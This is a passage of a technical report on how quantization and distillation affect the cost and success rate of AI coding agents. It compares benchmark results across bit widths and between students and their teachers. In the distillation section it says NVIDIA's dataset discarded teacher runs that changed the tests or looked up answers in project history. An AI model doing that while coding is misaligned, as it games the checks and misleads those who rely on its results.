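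| Model | BF16 | 4-bit AWQ | 4-bit GPTQ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder, 7 billion | 27 | 25 | 23 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder, 14 billion | 39 | 32 | 34 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder, 32 billion | 48 | 37 | 38 |
| Devstral, 24 billion | 16 | 21 | 19 |

The three Qwen models together solved 114 problems at BF16 but only 94 and 95 at 4 bits, about a sixth fewer, and all six Qwen comparisons showed a drop. Mehboob and colleagues detect no statistically significant loss after correcting for the eight comparisons, but the problems were so hard for these models that the test could probably not have confirmed a loss of that size even if it was real.

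Quantization again changed the logs more than the scores. At BF16 the smallest Qwen model solved 17 problems without running any code and 10 after testing its program. Quantized with AWQ, it solved none without running code and 25 after testing. The average number of tool calls barely changed (2.26 against 2.29), so the shift did little harm here. On a task without a quick way to check the answer, the same model would have had to solve those 17 problems some other way or fail them.

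Devstral, by contrast, solved slightly more problems under GPTQ than at BF16 and almost stopped using the tool. At BF16, 77% of its tool calls were malformed, and under GPTQ nearly all of them were. The harness evidently didn't suit this model, so the comparison is weak evidence of how quantization would affect it in a harness that did.

### A trial on real projects

A five-call limit excludes the long tasks on which 4-bit agents would be most likely to struggle. Umans, which hosts open models for programmers, describes a less controlled trial on much longer work in *GLM-5.2 NVFP4*. For four days in the summer of 2026, it let volunteers use a 4-bit version of GLM-5.2, which has 744 billion parameters, on their own code. A third party had converted the model to NVFP4 after training, and the published scores on five benchmarks were all within about a point of the FP8 version's. The only agentic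 benchmark of the five was τ²-bench telecom, where Gemma's score did not reflect a doubling of its wrong calls.

The volunteers were delighted at first because the model ran at more than 200 tokens a second. Then several reported that it made more mistakes than the FP8 version, or that its reasoning broke down well before the context got long. One volunteer who had praised the model went back to FP8 about three hours later. Umans concluded that the model was not good enough for serious work and withdrew it.

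This experiment has obvious problems. The volunteers knew which version they were using, Umans had told them in advance that it doubted the model's quality, and nobody counted successes and failures. Umans also sells access to competing versions. Still, this is the only test here in which people used a 4-bit agent for hours on work they cared about.

Umans blames the conversion after training. It contrasts GLM-5.2 with Kimi K2.7-Code, which Moonshot prepared to work in 4 bits during the later stages of training. When NVIDIA converted that model to NVFP4, its score on SWE-bench Verified went from 74.1 to 74.3. But both versions have 4-bit weights, so while switching between the two formats didn't lower the score, we can't tell from this comparison what the model would have scored with more bits.

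Tests on Qwen3.8-27B also suggest that converting a model after training doesn't always damage it. Kim cites results in which NVIDIA's NVFP4 version scored within 1.6 points of the BF16 version on Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, and solved at least as many DeepSWE tasks. In a post for the company Quesma, *Benchmarking Qwen3.8 27B quantizations*, Migdał found that a 17 GB 4-bit version matched the 55 GB original on Terminal-Bench 2.1. GLM-5.2 is a much larger mixture-of-experts model, so the difference could lie in the model, the conversion or the volunteers' expectations. Only a controlled run of GLM-5.2 on long tasks would settle the question.

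The dispute matters little for DeepSeek V4 Pro, whose published scores already include any loss from its 4-bit experts. Umans adds that DeepSeek applied the rounding throughout the later training stages and generated the model's practice attempts with 4-bit weights.

### Below four bits

Short tests become misleading for models quantized to fewer than 4 bits. Kim's clearest example is a 3-bit version of Qwen3.8-27B that a research group at IST Austria made with the GSQ-RCO method. On AIME, a mathematics competition, it scored 96.9% against 97.7% for BF16. On DeepSWE, it fully solved an average of 29.0 tasks against 45.7 for BF16, or 63% as many.

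Under the formula from the start of this section, an extra fatal mistake in only about 0.3% of calls could be enough to lose 37% of the successes over 150 calls. No ordinary test of single answers would detect a change that small.

Kim then built versions designed for agents. The method, NariQ, works in these steps:

1. Record coding sessions in which the BF16 model acts as an agent, leaving out every project that appears in DeepSWE.
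2. Measure how far a quantized version departs from the original on these sessions, counting only the tokens that the model wrote itself. Long tool outputs fill most of the context, but the agent's success depends on its own tokens.
3. Estimate how much each matrix of weights contributes to that departure, and give more bits to the matrices that matter most, within a fixed total.
4. Tune the scales on a mixture of 70% coding sessions and 30% general material.

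The measure in step 2 is the **KL divergence**, which compares the probabilities that two models assign to the next token. It is zero if they are identical:

$$\mathcal{L} = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{M}|}\sum_{t \in \mathcal{M}} \text{KL}\big(p_{\text{BF16}}(\cdot \mid x_{<t}) \,\|\, p_{\text{quantized}}(\cdot \mid x_{<t})\big)$$

Here $\mathcal{M}$ is the set of tokens the model wrote and $x_{<t}$ is all the context before token $t$. An earlier 2-bit version tuned only on coding sessions scored 77.3% on AIME, and adding the general material in step 4 raised that to 86.0%.

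The table gives each version's results as a share of what BF16 achieved in the same harness. The first five rows are results published by Unsloth, a company that releases quantized models, and the last three are Kim's own:

| Version of Qwen3.8-27B | Bits per weight | DeepSWE tasks solved | Terminal-Bench score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsloth | 4.16 | 90% | 94% |
| Unsloth | 3.80 | 93% | 96% |
| GSQ-RCO | 3.00 | 63% | 87% |
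| Unsloth | 2.85 | 72% | 90% |
| Unsloth | 2.50 | 54% | 75% |
| NariQ | 3.00 | 107% | 102% |
| NariQ | 2.50 | 105% | 96% |
| NariQ | 2.00 | 75% | 84% |

In each of the first five rows, scores fall more on DeepSWE than on Terminal-Bench. One possible reason is that DeepSWE's tasks are longer. Another is that a DeepSWE task counts as solved only if every test passes.

NariQ's results at 3.0 and 2.5 bits are less certain than the table suggests, though they look as good as BF16's. Kim gave each DeepSWE task one attempt. BF16 solved 44 tasks, and the 3.0-bit and 2.5-bit versions solved 47 and 46. On the average share of tests passed, they were 1.9 and 1.5 points ahead of BF16, with standard errors of 3.2 and 3.6, so the data are still compatible with a true loss of 4 to 6 points. The Unsloth results come from a different harness with at least three passes per task, and dividing by each harness's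 own BF16 score doesn't remove all of the difference. Kim also developed the method and tested it on only one model.

If the result holds for other models, it matters most to small fleets. At about 2.5 bits, the expert weights of the reference model would fit on seven H100s instead of 12, as calculated earlier. NariQ is the best evidence so far that an agent could still be useful when compressed that far. But the reference model is about 60 times larger than Qwen3.8-27B, and DeepSeek trained it for 4-bit weights, so rounding it again could reduce its quality more. Estimates should assume 4 bits as the normal case and treat 2.5 bits as possible for a skilled operator.

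Migdał also tested 2-bit and 1-bit versions. A 10.7 GB 2-bit version did noticeably worse than BF16 on Terminal-Bench and somewhat worse on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. On the tasks that both versions solved, it took as many turns but wrote about a quarter more tokens, which offsets part of the saving in chips. The 1-bit versions scored about the same as random guessing on GPQA, and did worse the longer they reasoned. Migdał didn't run the 8-bit version on Terminal-Bench and kept the context memory at 16 bits throughout, so the test doesn't show how compressing the context affects quality. Unsloth has since replaced most of the files that Migdał used.

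### Whether token-level divergence predicts success

Computing the KL divergence on a few documents takes minutes, while running an agent benchmark takes days. In *auto-bench*, Schwartz tested whether KL divergence could replace the benchmark by running each of 21 quantized versions of Qwen3.5-2B, a model with only 2 billion parameters, on 500 SWE-bench Verified tasks.

Versions with a divergence above 0.15 solved 1% of the tasks or fewer, and most of them ran into the time limit again and again. Below that level the divergence didn't predict much:

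| Version | KL divergence | Tasks solved, of 500 |
|---|---|---|
| BF16 original | 0 | 28 |
| 8-bit (Q8_0) | 0.001 | 37 |
| 5-bit (Q5_K_M) | 0.008 | 62 |
| 4-bit (Q4_K_S) | 0.027 | 19 |
| 3-bit (UD-Q3_K_XL) | 0.052 | 48 |
| 2-bit (UD-IQ2_M) | 0.268 | 1 |

A 5-bit version solved more than twice as many tasks as the original, a difference too large to be due to chance in which tasks were sampled. Rounding the weights probably didn't make the model a better programmer. A model that solves 5.6% of tasks probably fails mostly because of problems such as getting stuck in loops, and a small random change to the weights may break some of those loops. The experiment used a weak model and one attempt per task, so it can't show how quantization would affect a strong agent.

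A tester can still use divergence to rule out hopeless versions before spending money on agent runs, but it shouldn't replace those runs. Measuring it only on tokens that the agent wrote, as Kim did, is more sensible than measuring it on ordinary text. Kim used it to choose between recipes, then checked the finished versions on real tasks.

### A sharp loss at 8 bits

*Towards Efficient Agents* (Lin, Zhen and colleagues, 2025), a report from Huawei, found a much larger loss at 8 bits than the other tests did. It compares a 16-bit model with an INT8 version on Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very difficult academic questions. The INT8 version generated tokens 45% faster, but its success rate was 61.7%, against 88.2% for the 16-bit model. Its time spent recovering from errors was 55 seconds per task instead of 5, and its total time per task was 85 seconds instead of 50. Jang and colleagues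 found no significant loss of score at 8 bits in any of their ten pairings, and Red Hat's FP8 results were within 5 points of full precision in every harness.

The most likely technical reason is the activations. Lin and colleagues list 8 bits for both weights and activations, while Jang and colleagues tested 8-bit weights with 16-bit activations. Activations are harder to round than weights, and a poorly tuned conversion could account for much of the loss, as it did for the large Llama model that Kurtić and colleagues converted again more carefully.

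But the comparison is also hard to trust. Lin and colleagues do not say which model they tested, how many questions and seeds they used, or how they converted the model. The set-up they do describe is for a different benchmark, a Chinese web-search test, on which their own 7- and 38-billion-parameter models scored 18.3% and 34.6%. A success rate of 88.2% on Humanity's Last Exam would have been far above any published score at the time. Perhaps "task success" here means something easier than a right answer, such as finishing without a formatting error.

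The table therefore can't be used to estimate how much quality an agent loses at INT8. It does illustrate how retries can cancel out a gain in speed, so any test of a quantized agent should record the total time per task. If an 8-bit agent loses 26 points, the operator should suspect a faulty conversion before blaming the lower precision.

### Reading a result by bits, length and baseline errors

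These studies suggest the following starting assumptions. The right-hand column is the share of the full-precision model's successes that the quantized agent keeps:

| Weights | Short tests | Tasks of about 150 calls |
|---|---|---|
| 8 bits | No loss | At least as good as 4 bits |
| 4 bits, trained at that precision | Published scores include any loss | Published scores include any loss |
| 4 bits, converted after training | A loss of 0–3 points | 90–100% |
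| 2.5–3 bits, ordinary conversion | Sometimes under a point | 25–70% |
| 2.5–3 bits, tuned on agent sessions | A loss of 0–2 points | About 100%, on one model |
| 2 bits | A loss of 10 points or more on hard mathematics | 75% or less |

The row for ordinary 4-bit conversions may then need adjusting for the model's own mistakes. A tester should run the full-precision model on the target tasks and measure what share of its tool calls fail. If the share is well below 1%, the row needs no change. If it is several percent, the tester should assume that 4 bits will double it until a test shows otherwise. If the failure rate doubles and nine in ten mistakes are repaired, success over 150 calls would fall from 94% to 89% for a model whose calls fail 0.4% of the time at full precision, and from 74% to 55% for one whose calls fail 2% of the time.

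These numbers all come from coding and customer-service tasks, where a program or a database check decides whether the agent succeeded. Fewer mistakes in research produce an error message, so it is safer to assume that the agent repairs half of them. The model with a 2% failure rate would then finish 22% of its 150-call tasks at full precision and 5% at 4 bits. With completion rates this low, the operator would do better to fix the tool calls, or to split the work into shorter tasks with a check after each, than to focus on the number of bits.

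## Distilled models: making a smaller model and counting the saving

Distillation replaces a model, the teacher, with a smaller one, the student, that learns from it, whereas quantization keeps every weight and stores each in fewer bits. A student can have a fiftieth of its teacher's weights or fewer, so no other technique reduces the minimum memory needed as far. Training a student takes little chip time if the teacher is already trained. It is less clear how much of the teacher's ability the student keeps on long agent tasks, and nearly all the evidence dates from 2026.

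### Three ways to teach a student

At every position in a text, a language model gives each token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. Let $q(v)$ be the teacher's probability for token $v$ and $p(v)$ the student's.

The most direct method trains the student until its probabilities match the teacher's. The loss at each position is

$$\sum_v q(v)\,\log\frac{q(v)}{p(v)}$$

This is the same KL divergence that Kim used to compare a quantized model with its original. In a small example from Hugging Face's *distilling 100b models 40x faster with trl*, the teacher's most likely next token is "way", with a log-probability of −0.4. The student gives "way" only −1.1 and gives "best" a higher probability. Training on the loss raises the student's probability for "way" and adjusts its probabilities for "best", "only", "right" and every other candidate, so one position provides much more information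 than a single correct word would.

The drawback is the volume of data. A vocabulary can have about 248,000 tokens, which at two bytes per probability takes roughly 500 kB for each token of text. Saving only the most likely tokens takes less space, but according to *Thoughts on knowledge distillation*, a post on the forum of the AI developer Nous Research, it biases the student because it cuts off the whole tail of the distribution. Saving a random sample of the distribution avoids the bias but adds noise.

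Training on the teacher's recorded work needs only text. The teacher carries out tasks as an agent, and the student learns to write what the teacher wrote:

$$-\sum_t w_t \sum_j \log p(y_{t,j})$$

Here $y_{t,j}$ is token $j$ of the teacher's step $t$, and the weight $w_t$ is 1 in the plain version. Tool outputs stay in the context but don't count towards the loss. The method works with any teacher whose output the operator can record.

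A known weakness of this method is that the student is trained only on situations the teacher encountered. If the student later makes a mistake the teacher would have avoided, it ends up in a context unlike any in the recordings and is more likely to go wrong again. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) notes that this effect, called exposure bias, compounds over long agent runs.

On-policy distillation addresses the problem by letting the student do the work:

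1. The student attempts a task with real tools.
2. The teacher reads the transcript and gives its own probability for each token $y$ that the student wrote.
3. Training raises the probability of tokens that the teacher rates higher than the student did, and lowers the others. In the simplest version the signal for each token is $\log q(y) - \log p(y)$.
4. The updated student attempts new tasks.

In the Hugging Face example, a student that generated "best" would get a score of −1.3 − (−0.5) = −0.8, and training would make "best" less likely. A fuller version compares several candidate tokens at each position and minimises the reverse KL divergence, $\sum_v p(v)\log\frac{p(v)}{q(v)}$. The penalty is largest for tokens to which the student gives a high probability, $p(v)$, and the teacher a low one, $q(v)$.

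Thinking Machines Lab's *On-Policy Distillation* places this method between the two usual ways of training an agent. Like reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for succeeding at a task, it trains the student on its own attempts. But reinforcement learning typically gives one reward for a whole run, while here the teacher grades every token. Maginative's *Thinking Machines Claims 30x Cost Cut for Training AI Models* compares this to a chess program that marks each move of your own game. The training software LMSYS (2026) describes can use the teacher's grades alone or combine them with rewards for completed tasks.

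| Method | What the teacher must supply | Where the chip time goes |
|---|---|---|
| Matching probabilities | Probabilities for many candidates at every position | The teacher reads the training text once |
| Recorded work | Finished runs, as text | The teacher carries out every task, often several times |
| On-policy | A probability for at least each token the student wrote | The student carries out every task and the teacher reads the transcripts |

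### What a student costs to make

For NVIDIA's *OPEN-SWE-TRACES*, Ahmad, Ludwig and colleagues (2026) had two open teacher models, MiniMax-M2.5 and Qwen3.5-122B, work on 20,000 real code changes in nine programming languages. They discarded runs that hit the turn limit, changed the tests or looked up the answer in the project's history, and published the remaining 207,489. By their token counts, which seem to include the discarded runs, the teachers wrote about 6.8 billion tokens. The baseline fleet of 1,000 agents would write that much in under three days. A student model for one narrow use needs far less teacher output. For *CoT-Proxy* (2026), the researchers ran a closed teacher eight times on each of 500 tasks and kept the 2,970 of 4,000 runs that solved the task.

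On-policy distillation costs more to organise, because the student, the teacher and the training program normally run at the same time. *Collect for Coverage, Replay with Evidence* (2026) used four GPU servers, one for the teacher, two for the student's attempts and one for training. He, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-OPD*, a study from Baidu and several universities, measured the cost on about 4,000 coding tasks. They also tried an offline variant, in which the untrained student does all the tasks once, the teacher scores them once, and training then reuses the saved scores:

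| GPU-hours | Qwen3.5-9B as student | GLM-4.5-Air as student |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary on-policy distillation | 1,024 | 2,808 |
| Offline variant | 416 | 768 |
| of which student's attempts | 176 | 368 |
| of which teacher's scoring | 48 | 160 |
| of which training | 192 | 240 |

The offline variant cut GPU-hours by 59% and 73%, and the number of GPUs needed at once from 64 to 32. Its 416 GPU-hours equal about 17 GPUs running for a day. It may lose some of the benefit on hard tasks. On the demanding SWE-bench Pro, the 9-billion-parameter student gained 0.6 to 2.1 points offline and 2.5 to 2.8 points with ordinary on-policy distillation. On the easier SWE-bench Verified, one offline version gained the most.

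The teacher can come from a different model family. Distilling DeepSeek-V4-Flash into GLM-4.5-Air, using a crude mapping between their vocabularies, raised GLM-4.5-Air's SWE-bench Pro score from 35.8% to 39.7%. This was a larger gain than it got from GLM-5.2, a teacher in its own family.

A distillation run can also fail without the loss showing it. When He and colleagues trained GLM-4.5-Air with the reverse-KL loss on the student's 128 most likely tokens, the loss kept falling while the model's output degenerated into repetition. They suspect that the student lowered its loss by shifting probability to tokens outside the 128, which the teacher never scored. Scoring only the token that the student wrote avoided the collapse. An operator therefore has to run agent tasks during training to know whether it is working, which adds to the compute required.

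All these computing estimates assume that a teacher already exists. For small models trained from scratch, Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues (2025) found in *Distillation Scaling Laws* that distillation beats ordinary training up to a certain amount of computing if a teacher already exists or will serve many students. That amount grows with the size of the student. If the developer needs only one student and would have to train the teacher first, ordinary training uses the chips better. A group with access to a strong open model already has a teacher, so it is in the first situation.

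### One chip instead of twelve

Alibaba's Qwen3.6-27B, a dense model with 27 billion parameters, is about the size of a student model that might replace DeepSeek V4 Pro, the reference model. It stores 59 times fewer parameters but uses only 1.8 times fewer to compute each token, because the reference model activates just 49 billion of its 1.6 trillion parameters per token. At NVFP4's 4.5 bits per weight, the small model takes up about 15 GB and fits on one H100 with 65 GB to spare, while the reference model needs 12 H100s.

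The throughput count improves much less. With short contexts, the small model needs about 54 billion operations per token and the reference model 98 billion. Long contexts favour the reference model. According to the model card reproduced in Mirai's Qwen3.6-27B Medium Quantization, three in every four of the small model's 64 layers use a form of attention whose memory doesn't grow with the context. The other 16 layers have eight key and value heads of 256 numbers each, so they need

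$$16 \times 8 \times 256 \times 2\ \text{bytes} \approx 66\ \text{kB per token}$$

The large reference model compresses its contexts so heavily that it needs only about 33 kB of memory per token. An agent with the average AA-AgentPerf context of 27,000 tokens therefore takes up 0.9 GB in the large model, compared with 1.8 GB in the small one.

How these effects add up depends on how many chips share the large model. An agent that receives 30 tokens a second leaves 33 milliseconds per token. At the 75% of rated memory speed that Erdil assumes, an H200 can read 120 GB in that time. A GB300 can read about 200 GB, if its memory is as fast as the B200's. Subtracting the weights that each GPU must read and dividing the rest by one agent's context gives a ceiling on agents per GPU:

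| | Reference model | 27-billion dense model | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | 920 GB | 15 GB | 61 |
| H100s to hold them | 12 | 1 | 12 |
| Operations per token, short context | 98 billion | 54 billion | 1.8 |
| Ceiling on agents per GPU, eight H200s | 18 | 59 | 3.3 |
| Ceiling on agents per GPU, rack of 72 GB300s | 208 | 104 | 0.5 |

(The H200 figure for the reference model assumes even routing, so a batch of about 145 agents reads roughly 90% of the experts.)

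On a single eight-GPU server, the large model spends most of each pass reading expert weights, and the small model is more than three times as fast. On a rack, 72 GPUs share the experts, so each reads only 13 GB of weights per pass, about the size of the entire small model. The small model is slower there because its contexts take up more memory.

Real servers fall well short of these ceilings. In measurements, the reference model served 1.4 agents per H200 and 57.5 per GB300. The large model probably falls further short than the small one, because its tokens travel between chips at every layer, while a single chip can run the small model. There seems to be no comparable public measurement for a dense model of this size. A reasonable estimate is that the small model serves 1.8 times as many agents per chip as the large one, with a range of 0.5 to 3 times. The baseline fleet of 1,000 agents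 would then need about 10 GB300s instead of 18, with a range of 6 to 36.

He and colleagues measured GPU-hours on the same hardware and tasks, which allows a rough check. GLM-4.5-Air, a mixture-of-experts model with 106 billion parameters, has 12 times as many parameters as Qwen3.5-9B but used only 2.1 times the GPU-hours to attempt the tasks. Among the teachers, GLM-5.2, with 744 billion parameters, took 3.3 times as long to score transcripts as Qwen3.6-27B, though the transcripts came from different students and may differ in length. Both results fit the pattern that chip time per task rises far more slowly than total parameters when the larger model is sparse.

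A student model can itself be sparse, which reduces both memory use and arithmetic. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B has 35 billion parameters and activates 3 billion. At 4.5 bits it takes up about 20 GB, and it needs one-sixteenth of the reference model's arithmetic per token. On the same model card, it scores 4 points lower than its dense counterpart on SWE-bench Pro (49.5 against 53.5) and nearly 8 points lower on Terminal-Bench 2.0.

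### Students beside their teachers

Studies of distilled agents mostly report how much the student model improved. Only some also report how far it still trails the teacher, which someone replacing a large model needs to know.

He and colleagues used on-policy distillation to train Qwen3.5-9B on 5,000 coding tasks, with Qwen3.6-27B as the teacher. The smaller model's score on SWE-bench Pro rose from 35.9% to 39.4%. The study gives no scores for the teacher, and the only ones available are from Alibaba Cloud's own tests, which put it at 53.5% on SWE-bench Pro and 77.2% on SWE-bench Verified.

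Ahmad and colleagues trained Qwen3-Coder-30B-A3B, a sparse model with 3 billion active parameters, on their recordings. Their best student answers without a reasoning phase. It learned that style from Qwen3.5-122B, which is therefore the fairest teacher to compare it with.

Liang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-growth*, trained a student model using both a teacher's recorded work and reinforcement learning. One model plants bugs in working code, and the student and the teacher, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, each get four attempts to fix them. If the student always fails and the teacher succeeds at least twice, the student trains on the teacher's successful runs. If the student succeeds sometimes but less often than the teacher, it trains by reinforcement learning. Liang and colleagues tested the student on SWE-bench Pro and on Terminal-Bench 2.1, which was not used in training.

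| Study and test | Student before | Student after | Teacher | Student's score as a share of the teacher's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| He and colleagues, SWE-bench Verified | 57.9 | 60.5 | 77.2 | 75% → 78% |
| He and colleagues, SWE-bench Pro | 35.9 | 39.4 | 53.5 | 67% → 74% |
| Ahmad and colleagues, SWE-bench Verified | 51.6 | 61.7 | 72.0 | 72% → 86% |
| Ahmad and colleagues, SWE-bench Pro | 28.4 | 36.8 | 53.6 | 53% → 69% |
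| Liang and colleagues, SWE-bench Pro | 27.7 | 31.7 | 38.5 | 72% → 82% |
| Liang and colleagues, Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 11.0 | 17.2 | 42.1 | 26% → 41% |

The harness distorts some of these shares. Qwen3.5-9B solved 35.9% of SWE-bench Pro in the Baidu study but 26% (192 of 731 tasks) when Liang and colleagues ran it. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B scored 38.5% in their harness and 49.5% in Alibaba's. If the Baidu harness also lowered its teacher's score by 11 points, the student would have reached about 93% of the teacher's score on SWE-bench Pro instead of 74%. Only the comparison by Liang and colleagues tested student and teacher under the same conditions throughout.

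None of these students matched its teacher, and all the teachers are smaller than the reference model. Going from 1.6 trillion parameters to 27 billion is a much larger reduction than those tested here, so the loss in quality could be larger too.

The choice of recordings matters, and studies disagree on whether to include failed runs. Slinko, Zavidnyi and colleagues (2026), in *Step Rejection Fine-Tuning*, trained a 32-billion-parameter model that began at 7.0% on SWE-bench Verified. Training on 5,000 successful runs brought it to 30.9%, and adding 5,000 failed ones lowered that to 28.5%. They then paid $660 for Claude 4 Sonnet to label each step of the failed runs and set the weight $w_t$ to zero for harmful steps. Those steps stayed in the student's context, so it could learn to recover from them without learning to write them. The student reached 32.2%, which was 1.3 points higher than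 with successful runs alone (95% confidence interval 0.4 to 2.3), even though the labeller found only 28% of the steps that human experts considered harmful. The paper gives no score for the teacher.

Ahmad and colleagues found that keeping failed runs raised the score on SWE-bench Verified by 2 to 3 points, and by 7 or more on a version of the benchmark with eight other languages. They had already thrown out the most broken runs, and dropping every failure would have left only 65,244 of their 207,489 recordings, so the gain may come from having more data. In the Baidu study, training on unfiltered recordings lowered the SWE-bench Pro score of an already fairly good student model from 35.9% to 34.5%. Recorded work seems to help weak students a lot, but good ones only if someone has prepared it carefully.

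A stronger teacher doesn't always make a better student either. *Agentic Large Language Models* describes a "small model learnability gap", in which small students learn more from the short reasoning of weaker teachers than from the long reasoning of strong ones. The results of Ahmad and colleagues fit this. MiniMax-M2.5, which wrote the recordings that include reasoning, scores 80.2% on SWE-bench Verified, 8 points above Qwen3.5-122B. But the student scored 59.3% when it reasoned and 61.7% when it didn't. Ahmad and colleagues think more training might reverse the order.

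### Longer and less familiar tasks

A common worry is that distilled models seem nearly as good as their teachers on routine work but fall behind on long or novel tasks. If so, this matters more for research than for most uses.

A distilled model plausibly falls further behind its teacher on long tasks, because small error rates compound over many calls, as they do for quantized agents. A student that makes an extra fatal mistake in 0.2% of its calls would keep 86% of the teacher's successes on tasks of 75 calls but only 55% on tasks of 300. The table above is consistent with this, since in all three studies the student's share of the teacher's score is lower on the harder or less familiar test. But the students were already further behind on those tests before distillation, and distillation narrowed the gap in every row. SWE-bench Pro tasks are also harder than SWE-bench Verified tasks for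 reasons unrelated to length. A clean test would group one benchmark's tasks by number of calls and compare student and teacher in each group, which none of these comparisons does.

*Stochastic Teacher Intervention for Agentic On-Policy Distillation* (2026) offers indirect support. Its method, in which the teacher steps in on some of the student's turns during training, beat ordinary on-policy distillation by the widest margin on the longest tasks, such as simulated science experiments. The margin was also larger for a student of 0.6 billion parameters than for one of 1.7 billion. Ordinary distillation therefore seems to fall furthest short on long tasks and with weak students. *Dense Is Not Enough* (2026) suggests this may be because grading every token equally dilutes the teaching over a long run. A token on which the two models disagree strongly may not affect the outcome, while a single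 inconspicuous decision can determine it.

The evidence on unfamiliar tasks is stronger. When Liang and colleagues trained a student only on recorded work from more than 6,500 software repairs, its score rose from 27.7% to 30.8% on SWE-bench Pro and fell from 11.0% to 9.8% on Terminal-Bench 2.1. The fall is within the noise, but the student showed no gain on Terminal-Bench, which it hadn't trained for and where its teacher scores 42.1%. Adding reinforcement learning raised scores on both benchmarks. Increasing the source tasks from 101 to 1,000 then raised the full method's score from 32.0% to 33.3% on SWE-bench Pro, but its Terminal-Bench score went from 17.5% to 16.1%.

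Ahmad and colleagues found the same limit with programming languages. A student trained only on Python runs solved 43.1% of tasks in other languages, compared with 57.1% after training on all nine languages. On Python tasks, the two versions' scores were about a point apart. Even changing the harness lowered their students' scores by about 1 to 5 points. So a student is weakest outside what its recordings cover, and the obvious fix is to record a wider range of runs. That is easier for programming languages than for AI research, where much of the work is supposed to be new.

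The gap between larger and smaller models can be much wider on research-like tasks. *Collect for Coverage, Replay with Evidence* compares Qwen3.5-27B with Qwen3.5-9B on software engineering and on "deep research", which means answering hard questions by searching documents. Before any distillation, the larger model led by 14, 15 and 32 points on the three scores reported. The gap also depends on the pair of models. Among the older Qwen3 models, the intended teacher led its student by only 4.6 points on a deep-research benchmark, and the researchers dropped the experiment because there was too little to teach.

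One study looked at what students copy. Oderinwale (2026), in *Agent trajectories as programs*, reduced the runs of ten coding agents to sequences of actions such as searching, editing and testing. One of the agents, SWE-agent-LM-32B, had learned from the recorded work of Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The comparison uses the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which is 0 if two agents choose each action equally often and 1 if they have no action in common:

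$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,\text{KL}(p_a \,\|\, m) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\text{KL}(p_b \,\|\, m)$$

Here $p_a$ and $p_b$ are the two agents' action frequencies, $m$ is their average, and the KL divergence uses base-2 logarithms. The student and teacher were 0.25 apart, compared with 0.52 for models of different generations from one family and 0.53 for the same model in two different harnesses. The student's actions were also less varied than the teacher's, with entropy 0.41 bits lower.

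The student had evidently picked up the teacher's habits. It is much less clear that those habits made it succeed, because its successful runs shared 20.4% of the teacher's tool patterns and its failed runs shared 19.3%. Oderinwale also found that agents fail most often on tasks that combine steps they have managed separately, less often on tasks with new actions, and least often on familiar tasks. That result pools all the agents, so it is evidence that novelty is hard for language-model agents in general, but it can't show that it is harder for distilled ones.

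A reasonable estimate is that a student succeeds 75–85% as often as its teacher on the kind of task it trained for, and 40–70% as often on long or unfamiliar tasks. Research agents are closer to the lower range. These figures come from students at most about four times smaller than their teachers. They cover only single attempts, so they exclude the chip time a weaker agent spends on retries.

### Distillation, better data or later training

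Small models have improved so quickly that a large teacher may look less necessary than it is, or distillation may get credit for gains that came from elsewhere. Alibaba Cloud reports that Qwen3.6-27B beats Qwen3.5-397B-A17B, the company's previous open flagship with 15 times as many parameters, on every major coding benchmark it lists. The model card adds the missing comparison, which is with the previous model of the same size:

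| | Qwen3.5-27B | Qwen3.5-397B-A17B | Qwen3.6-27B |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 75.0 | 76.2 | 77.2 |
| SWE-bench Pro | 51.2 | 50.9 | 53.5 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 41.6 | 52.5 | 59.3 |

The older small model already matched the flagship on software issues. It was 11 points behind on Terminal-Bench, but the next generation more than made up that gap at the same size. The improvement could come from a stronger teacher, better data or more reinforcement learning, and it isn't possible to separate these causes using benchmark scores. The scores are also the developer's own.

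Controlled experiments can separate them, at least for small gains. In the Baidu study, reinforcement learning added 1.3 points on SWE-bench Verified, on-policy distillation 2.6 to 3.8, and imitating the teacher's recorded runs cost 3.1. Liang and colleagues compared the parts of their method from a common starting point:

| First full training round | SWE-bench Pro | Terminal-Bench 2.1 |
|---|---|---|
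| Teacher's recorded work only | 29.1 | 11.3 |
| Reinforcement learning only | 28.5 | 12.0 |
| Both | 30.2 | 16.0 |

The scores on SWE-bench Pro are hardly distinguishable, given standard deviations of about one point. On Terminal-Bench, combining the teacher's recordings with reinforcement learning is clearly better than using either alone. Reinforcement learning needs some successes to learn from, and the recordings provide them on tasks that the student always failed. Before training, the student had failed all four attempts on 47 of 63 generated tasks, and the teacher had solved 17 of those 47 at least once. In the next round, reinforcement learning alone did nearly as well as both together, so the recordings seem to matter most at the beginning.

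The same study also tried a teacher that was no better than the student. Qwen3.5-9B solved 192 of 688 SWE-bench Pro tasks and the student 195, but after training with this teacher the student solved 208. This teacher had little general ability to pass on, so the gain came from its examples on particular tasks where it was stronger, and from extra practice. Some of the gain may be luck, since individual results change a lot between versions. With the stronger teacher, for example, the student solved 65 tasks it had failed before and failed 44 it had solved.

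Developers seldom disclose whether their cheaper models are distilled. When they do, the distillation often had a purpose other than making a smaller model. *IQuest-Q1* (2026) describes merging four specialist models into one student by on-policy distillation, much as DeepSeek did for the reference model. He and colleagues note that companies mainly use the method this way, with a student the same size as its teachers, which saves no chips. Outsiders therefore usually can't tell how much of a good 27-billion-parameter model's quality comes from a larger model, or whether its owner could make the next one without such a teacher. Running the model takes the same number of chips either way.

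## Judging research quality and the cost of retries

Most of the scores in the last three sections come from agents that repair software or serve customers. AI research includes similar tasks, but also some that no test suite can grade. A weak agent that needs many attempts can still save chip time if each attempt uses little of it, so an estimate needs to include both how often an agent succeeds at research and how much chip time its failures use.

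### What the benchmarks cover

A fleet of research agents would do several kinds of work, and benchmarks cover them very unevenly:

| Work | Example | What decides whether it succeeded | Benchmark coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineering towards a fixed number | Making a training run finish sooner | A program, within minutes or hours | Good |
| Open-ended experiments | Finding out how to control a model's personality traits | Experts who read the whole study | A handful of cases |
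| Choosing which idea to pursue | Dropping a method that keeps failing | Results that may arrive months later | Almost none |

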